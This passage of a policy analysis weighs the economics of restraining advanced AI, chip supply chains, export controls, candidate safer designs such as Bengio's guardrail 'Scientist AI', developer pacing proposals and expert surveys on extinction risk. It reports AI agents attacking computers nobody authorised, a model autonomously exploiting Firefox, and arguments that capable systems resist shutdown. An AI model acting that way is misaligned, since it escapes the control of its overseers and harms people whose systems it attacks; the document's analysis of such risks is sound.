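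Past spending still matters politically. In 2026 the five companies' investment will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, so more of the money comes from leases, private lenders and bonds backed by data centres. A limit that made data centres less valuable would hurt investors outside the technology industry, and they would lobby against it.

Lost profits are a cost to a developer's owners, but they are a poor measure of the cost to the public, because customers who can't buy a better model will spend some of the money at other firms. Lost profits do predict who will resist restraint. Carollo and his colleagues note that companies that build AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

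The loss of public benefits, above all medical ones, is the drawback of restraint that should worry everyone. National output figures miss some of these benefits, such as good medical advice that a patient gets free from a chatbot. A limit on future models would leave existing benefits in place, but people would lose cures that those models might have found, and nobody can count these in advance.

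### Growth against survival

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, offers a way to compare extra wealth with extra risk. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, a planner who cares about everyone decides how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year it raises consumption by a rate g and has a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner should continue as long as

g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, one more year gains 10% of a year's consumption and costs 1% of 6, or 6%, so the planner starts. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for more money. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

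The time v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing (logarithmic utility), v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer. The chance that everyone has died by then is 33%. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted about a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts in either case.

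The result changes if AI also lengthens lives through better medicine, because there are then years of life on both sides of the comparison and the declining value of extra money matters less. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones's findings as showing that explosive growth is worth the existential risk only if utility is close to logarithmic or if people can expect to live much longer. The article objects that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without analyzing what it would gain by doing so.

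The answers are also fragile. A forum post that extends the model to pauses, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, was corrected in August 2025. The original code had found answers that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. The corrected code finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

### How much safety is worth buying

Jones later asked a more practical question. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. They get this figure from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, so nobody is putting a price on a particular person. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

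1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

for each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 5% of output. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations count for nothing.

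*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at a higher figure. The planner in its model would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate even a risk of about 1%, which is near the bottom of the range of expert estimates. But this figure assumes the risk would be eliminated entirely, and no available policy can guarantee that.

A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) asked how much risk Jones assumed each dollar removes. Jones's answer depends on this figure, which nobody has measured. One per cent of American output is about $320 billion, or $940 a person, so a year of such spending would only need to lower the risk of death by about 0.01 percentage points to pay for itself. This calculation leaves open whether safety researchers could use that much money well.

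### The break-even for a year's delay

The same method can test a delay. Suppose that holding back AI for a year costs each person $10,000. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least

$10,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.1%

or one in a thousand. That would be enough if it cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%. And $10,000 is about 18 times what Furman's estimate suggests the boom is now adding per American. At $550, the break-even is about one in 18,000.

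Now suppose that AI would have prevented half of the deaths in the year of delay. About 0.9% of Americans die each year, so the delay itself would expose the average person to an extra 0.45% risk of death. The break-even rises to

0.1% + 0.45% = 0.55%

This is more than five times higher, and over four fifths of it comes from medicine. People could therefore agree on every economic figure and still disagree about delay, because some expect AI to cure most diseases soon and others do not.

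The medical term could be too large. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children too. If AI would have given each patient another ten years, and the average American has about 40 left, each death AI prevents should count for about a quarter as much as a death from extinction. The break-even then falls to about 0.21%. A delay also causes fewer deaths if doctors can get many of the same cures from existing models.

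The economic term could be too small. If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer in the first year, and in every later year, than they would otherwise have been. The average American would lose over $6,000 in the first year alone, though people who were already much richer would miss the money less.

To be worthwhile, a delay must also reduce the risk, and it will do that only if somebody uses the time well. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a delay would still postpone any catastrophe. At a 10% risk of extinction, a one-year delay would give each person an extra tenth of a year of life on average, worth about $25,000 if 40 years of life are valued at $10 million. But on these assumptions, the medical benefits lost, worth $45,000, would outweigh this gain.

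### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger of advanced AI widely known, now argues against waiting long to build it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing, which he expects superintelligence to cure.

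In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people now alive even if the chance that it kills them all is as high as 97%. Someone who kept the death rate of a healthy young adult forever would live about 1,400 years on average. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 or so that an average person has left.

Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress in safety, people's preference for sooner benefits and the declining value of very long lives. In these models it is still often better to accept a high risk of catastrophe, though he doesn't present 97% as an acceptable risk. In many cases the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause briefly before full use, when researchers can test the real system and learn the most per month. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

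The argument considers only people alive now. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he has set aside the question of how to minimise the risk of extinction for its own sake. Anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations would be a further tragedy will accept much less risk. A commenter there predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that the perspective of existing people may be part of a sensible position, so its implications are worth working out. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls such acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and older than most of the people it would put at risk.

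Whether a person should want to delay advanced AI depends heavily on their age. An American of 80 has about a 5% chance of dying within the year, and a child of ten has about a 0.01% chance. Suppose that AI will cure everything and that waiting a year cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The child should then want to wait, and the 80-year-old should not. They could not each choose separately, because superintelligence would affect everyone.

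### A ban, a pause, pacing and safety rules

The break-even is also a way to compare kinds of restraint. The figures below are based on the earlier assumptions that a year's delay costs $10,000 a person and that AI would have prevented half of each year's deaths. For safety rules, the assumptions are that tests and audits add 1% to the $800 billion the five companies are investing this year, and that Americans pay the whole cost.

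| Measure | Delay | Break-even, money only | Break-even with medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | none | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| Pacing: half speed for two years | 1 year | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| Pause for one year | 1 year | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| Ban for 20 years | 20 years | 2% | 11% |

Safety rules that cause no delay cost so little that they would be worthwhile even if they had only a one in 400,000 chance of preventing extinction. Anyone who opposes them has to argue that they would lead to delays, or that they would make people feel safe without achieving anything.

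Pacing and a pause can achieve different things even if they cost the same. With pacing, researchers keep getting slightly stronger models to study, and companies keep earning money from them. A pause gives researchers more time with each existing model, but capability could jump when the pause ends, as it could after a perplexity limit. Bostrom's plan puts the pause as late as possible, which makes it more useful if everyone can recognise the right moment, but too late if they miss it.

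A long ban is justified only if it greatly reduces the risk. By these figures, someone who puts the risk at 5% could not justify the 20-year ban even if it eliminated the risk, while someone who puts it at 25% could justify a ban that halved it. Banning only superintelligence would sacrifice fewer benefits, provided that narrower systems could still design drugs. Extinction is irreversible, but governments can lift a ban if safety research goes well. The 20-year figure leaves out the value of that option.

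All these calculations assume that every developer observes the limit. Suppose a one-year worldwide pause would cut the risk by one percentage point, but a pause only in the United States would cut it by 0.1 points because Chinese developers would carry on. The worldwide pause would be worthwhile even after counting the delay to new cures. The American pause would only break even financially, and it would not be worthwhile once that delay was counted, unless Americans could get the missing cures from abroad. According to the official ozone figures, the United States stood to gain even by acting alone, but with AI it might need China's agreement for restraint to be worthwhile.

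## Who makes advanced AI and what could replace it

Whether a limit could cover every AI developer depends on how many there are and how easily new ones can start. People who want to regulate AI as governments regulated CFCs point out that only a few companies train frontier models, and that these companies depend on even fewer chip makers. Critics reply that capabilities spread to cheap and free models within months. They add that CFC makers could sell substitute chemicals, but a general AI model has no substitute.

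The two sides are considering different stages of a technology's development. A company needs enormous sums and huge numbers of chips to be first to a new level of capability, but another can match it a year later with far less.

### From ASML to the frontier developers

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The cloud share is Synergy Research Group's figure for 2025 and covers all cloud computing, including work unrelated to AI.

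| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML (Netherlands) | the only maker |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | most of the supply |
| Chip design | Nvidia | over 66% of AI computing capacity in use |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | a little over 60% of the market |
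| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others | no agreed measure |

The AI chip supply chain is far more concentrated at the top than the CFC industry ever was. TSMC controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins a chip to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. A government that wanted to limit the supply of AI chips could start with a few factories.

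Such a limit would take effect quickly because the stock of chips is growing fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at the same rate, the chips in use today will supply 1/2.5², or 16%, of the total in two years. Stopping deliveries now would deny developers about 84% of the computing capacity they would otherwise have by then. They would keep the chips they already own, which are enough to train more models like today's.

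Developers also need more money than most newcomers could raise. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. He expects the two companies to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a short Chinese report on his forecast. He reasons that, because each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt, their half of the new chips will outperform everything installed earlier. The forecast assumes that both companies can keep paying for that much new capacity.

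The cloud companies are a convenient place to check who is using the chips, because many developers rent computing from them. The companies also profit from renting out more computing. Amazon, the largest of them, earned $46 billion in cloud revenue in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, according to *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. China is also building a separate supply chain. Huawei made roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 without TSMC's help, although its large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one. The United States and its allies could therefore restrict most, but not all, of the world's frontier computing by themselves.

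### What happens after a model is released

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, the small number of companies that could have trained it no longer matters.

Epoch AI tested whether one of these models, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, could break into the web browser Firefox. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before it reaches all users. GLM 5.3 used such fixes to identify the flaws they corrected, then built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent versions, without human help, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI ran the attacks offline and could not repeat them on Google's Chrome. Models small enough for a home computer are also improving. In 2025 they trailed the most advanced models by a year or less,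 according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

Running a model of a given ability also gets much cheaper over time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

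This is awkward for any law that uses spending to decide whom it covers. The Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. If the cost of training a model of a given ability also fell 13-fold a year, then after two years the same ability would cost

$100,000,000 ÷ 13² ≈ $592,000

and a company could buy it without coming anywhere near the threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold each year, but it would soon cover universities and small firms.

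Training costs probably fall more slowly than this. Roodman and Bye measured the price of using models, not of training them, and part of the early drop may come from companies charging extra for their newest models. They also found that after two years, the decline for any given score slows to about 4.7-fold per year. Even at that rate, the $100 million model would cost about $4.5 million to train two years later.

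Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too. This is reassuring for their investors but does little for security, since a criminal who wants to break into a browser needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one available.

Controlling a few frontier developers would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability. A delay of a few months could be enough to repair the most important software, but would probably be too short to prepare a defence against a designed pathogen, which might require a new vaccine. Supervising the first companies to reach a dangerous ability would matter much more for loss of control, because the first system capable of escaping control might do the damage before anyone copied it.

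### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States already uses the concentration of chip supply, though for a different purpose. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by smuggling chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries.

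A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026), the export control office of the US Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm says data centres already providing this service have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

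Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 chip has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s in one data centre or in several linked ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power for research but would struggle to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

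Most of the rule's effects are not yet visible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing. Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The chip rule could delay the model further. Z.AI did release a smaller model that it says performs as well as ones three or four times the size, so Chinese engineers may also be responding to the shortage by doing more with fewer chips.

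Distillation could weaken the controls because it lets Chinese developers draw on abilities that Americans paid to create, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. But distillation also weakens the objection that China would overtake a more cautious America. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, slower American progress would slow them too.

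The rule is binding, but it only restricts who may use the chips. An American company can train any model it likes on them. China also can't escape the restrictions by accepting safety tests, whereas a country shut out of the CFC trade could get back in by joining the Montreal Protocol. The rule therefore gives China a reason to build its own chips, but not to build safer models. The same document formally abolished an American plan to require licenses for exporting the parameters of the most advanced models, which had never been enforced.

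### Why refrigerator makers could switch

A refrigerator pumps a fluid around a closed loop. The fluid evaporates in pipes inside the cabinet and absorbs heat, then a compressor squeezes it until it condenses outside and releases that heat. The fluid must boil well below freezing, and for use in a kitchen it should not be poisonous or flammable. CFC-12 boils at −30°C, and its main replacement, HFC-134a, boils at −26°C. Manufacturers had to change the lubricating oil and adjust the compressor, but the new refrigerators kept food just as cold.

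The switch from CFCs was possible because their chlorine damages ozone, and a good refrigerant, such as HFC-134a, doesn't need to contain chlorine. In AI, by contrast, customers pay for the ability to make and carry out plans across many subjects, which is much of what makes loss of control dangerous. A substitute would have to keep most of this ability while removing the danger.

### Three candidates for AI

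Narrow AI systems lack generality. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot plan an escape from the computer it runs on. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the real danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and that developers should therefore build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

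Users of general models would lose a great deal if specialised systems replaced them. Biologists have some of the best narrow tools in science, yet they now report using language models almost as often as specialised systems like AlphaFold, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They use the language models to review literature, write and program, which no protein model can do. Makers of specialised software would gain from the switch, while OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their business. Misuse would still be possible, since a system that designs useful proteins might also design a toxin.

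*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" without autonomy. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train the system to explain the world rather than to please people or achieve goals. A scientist could ask it which of two drugs is more likely to work, but no one could use it to run a drug company.

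Users of a Scientist AI alone would lose AI agents, which do whole tasks by themselves and are one of the main things developers now sell. Bengio proposes letting companies keep their agents and use a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. Agent developers would profit too, because customers could trust their products with more tasks.

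The limit would have to be very low. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. If every action is just under the limit, the chance of at least one harmful action that day is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A much stricter guardrail would block many harmless actions, and customers would be tempted to switch it off. Someone could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. The idea has received little funding by the industry's standards. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop it, started in June 2025 with about $30 million, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in seven hours.

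The third candidate is a general model that people can reliably control. Developers already try to build one by training models to accept correction, limiting what the models can access, monitoring them and requiring a person's approval for risky steps. Users would lose a little speed and sometimes wait for permission. The present developers would keep their customers, and a company with a convincing method could charge more, as DuPont expected to do with its new refrigerants, so this is the only candidate that the industry has a strong reason to pursue.

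It is also the hardest to verify. The formula of HFC-134a shows that it contains no chlorine, but no test can yet show that a capable model has no hidden aims. A model that always obeys would also obey criminals, so developers would still need safeguards against misuse.

None of the three candidates is ready to replace today's models. DuPont's substitutes weren't ready in 1986 either, and the prospect of regulation helped to get them finished. But DuPont's chemists knew which compounds to try and how to tell whether one was safe. AI researchers still don't know how to tell whether the candidate that customers would accept most easily is safe.

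### Whether any developer has done what DuPont did

DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. No frontier developer has offered to give up its main product. Google is the company best placed to do so, since it earns most of its money from advertising and already makes narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

Anthropic has come closest to DuPont's first step. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing of powerful models. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for slower gains in capability, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in one incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable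 group of agents could take over the entire internet.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

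Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He believes an extra year or two for alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, both endorsed pacing. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on the limits and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested setting the limits by perplexity, the measure Pachocki proposed, although it measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't directly compare the model with people.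 They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

On the same day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
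2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example by making developers wait before they use a much stronger model to build the next one.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capability advances across the industry.

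Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The postponement is more substantial than the 14-day wait. If a company trains a new model every six months, the wait takes up less than 8% of the time between models, and the company can keep using its older models for research during it.

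Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. DuPont made a similar conditional promise in 1975 and acted on it 13 years later, after a large scientific review.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would protect it from competitors. Rules do favour large companies when compliance costs every company about the same. If audits cost each developer $50 million a year, they would add the equivalent of about 0.1% to Anthropic's computing bill, which is running at almost $40 billion a year, but 50% to that of a start-up that spends $100 million. A limit on the pace of progress could also preserve the current ranking of developers, and Anthropic published its principles three weeks after its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record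 on Epoch AI's capability index.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders can't easily check this. His better argument, which Stanton quotes, is that voluntary caution fails if one company defects, so the rules have to cover everyone. They would also cover Anthropic. A company looking only for protection would be unlikely to ask for a government that can block internal training, because such a government could take away a leader's advantage. Legislators could avoid burdening start-ups by exempting any company whose models are well behind the frontier.

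DuPont also expected to profit from the limits it supported, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. A company's motives are a reason to read its proposals carefully, and some of Amodei's proposals deserve more suspicion than others. Testing and embedded evaluators would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone. But he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, which would hurt competitors that undercut Anthropic's prices. His security argument for both measures is that authoritarian states shouldn't build powerful AI first. The measures still make his third step harder, because China would have to cooperate on safety with a government that was trying to keep it behind. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly for that reason.

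### Which promises bind anyone

Anthropic can end its 14-day wait, its postponement and its evaluators' access at any time. Altman's and Musk's endorsements don't require their companies to do anything. OpenAI had promised to halt at its "critical" level, and it continued when it could no longer rule out having reached that level.

Competing AI developers that agree to slow down could break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Congress solved a smaller version of this problem in 1998, when it eased companies' worries about sharing information on Y2K. An antitrust exemption would allow developers to agree on a slowdown, but it wouldn't require them to slow down.

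California's SB 53 is a partial remedy. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, the state could fine the company for ignoring it. But a developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

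## How far experts agree about AI risk

Legislators usually want to know whether experts agree about the danger before they turn developers' promises into law. But experts can agree that a danger exists and still disagree about its cause, its size or the remedy. When governments acted on ozone depletion, nuclear fallout and climate change, scientists had settled some but not all of these questions.

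| | Ozone, 1987 | Fallout, 1963 | Climate, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the danger exist? | Widely accepted | Fallout in people's bodies was certain, harm at low doses was not | Widely accepted |
| What causes it? | CFCs, though nobody had proved what caused the ozone hole | Nuclear tests, undisputed | Greenhouse gases, though their effect was not yet clear in temperature records |
| How large is it? | Rough forecasts from models | Anything from no deaths to many thousands | 1.5 to 4.5°C for doubled CO₂ |
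| What is the remedy? | Fewer CFCs, with substitutes still unfinished | No tests in the open air | Less fossil fuel, but no agreement on how much less |

Scientists disagreed most about the size of the danger from fallout, which had the simplest remedy. Governments did much less about climate change, although scientists agreed on much more of the science.

Most AI researchers accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree widely about how likely that is and what to do about it.

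### The survey of 2023

In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those it reached took part, or 2,778 people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave many of them one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

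| What is the chance that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| they do so within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| people's inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If one person in a group of ten changes their answer from 5% to 85%, the mean rises by eight percentage points, but the median may not change.

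Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could wipe people out, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave higher figures than the group asked the general question. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome look more likely. Grace and her colleagues also mention an experiment on college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower after they saw the odds of other rare events. The 5% median is therefore decent evidence that AI researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but a poor guide to how large the danger was.

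Other answers were just as mixed. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. About 55% said that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

The respondents underestimated how quickly AI would make some kinds of progress. They expected it to take about 22 years to prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish, and it took about three. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) discusses a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Many of the respondents who answered 5% were probably picturing a world with decades left to prepare.

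### What newer surveys add

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who already expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Researchers at University College London tried to ask about AI risk without suggesting any danger. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in the summer of 2024. They invited almost 100,000 authors and received 4,260 usable responses, or about 4%. Only 3.4% of those who answered this question named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand and reports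 in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding that group and the few who feared human disempowerment brings the share to at most 8.4%.

The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Similarly, most drivers wear a seat belt, though few would name a fatal crash as their greatest worry about owning a car. The London survey does show that most AI researchers were not preoccupied with extinction in 2024.

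In a survey of about 110 specialists, the people least worried about AI risk tended to know least about the arguments for it. According to figures repeated in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 78% agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and it underlies much of the fear of losing control of AI. The link between knowledge and worry could mean that the arguments persuade those who study them, or that only worried people bother to study them.

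Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group the 2023 extinction questions since, so it is hard to say how much the estimates have changed. Opinion about how fast AI should progress has probably shifted. In 2023, about 35% of respondents preferred slower progress over the next five years and 38% preferred faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, but this is a large change in three years.

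### An assessment without a treaty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment of AI. The more than 100 experts who contributed agree that AI is still becoming more capable, that criminals already misuse it, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves afterwards.

The experts are much less certain about the future of AI. Progress could stall, slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically, according to Computer Weekly, which lists shortages of energy, data and chips as possible constraints. The experts also report disagreement about how many jobs AI will affect. They say some people in the field find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because so much is at stake.

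Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Neither does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The countries that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the AI report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. The experts who wrote it had full discretion over the text, whereas the IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each climate report line by line.

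Line-by-line approval is slow and gives oil exporters a chance to weaken the wording. However, a government that has approved a finding can't easily dismiss it at the next round of talks. The AI experts could write more freely and publish a new edition within about a year, but no government has committed itself to anything they wrote.

The ozone assessments had more influence than either because a treaty depended on them. About 150 scientists produced the 1985 assessment, which gave the negotiators a common starting point, and the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews rely on later assessments. No government would have to respond to the next AI report, even if it found that the danger had doubled.

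### Rival views of the danger

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20% over about thirty years. He can think of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. Yoshua Bengio doesn't claim to know the odds, but he argues that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that developers should stop building autonomous agents they can't control.

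Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more certain, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. They argue that training rewards a system's behaviour without determining what it will want. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with similarly unforeseen wants would take the resources people need, even if it hated no one. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

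Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject both this outlook and the defence of the status quo. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. But they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine when the effects arrive. They would focus on reforming institutions and making society more resilient, so that attacks and accidents do less damage whichever model is involved.

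Others reject the extinction claim outright. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called it "complete B.S.," arguing that today's language models lack a real understanding of the physical world and can't plan as people do. Kohout (2026), in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, traces the recent headlines to ideologies common in the technology world. That origin is a good reason not to accept the claim on authority, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

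### How quickly AI could improve itself

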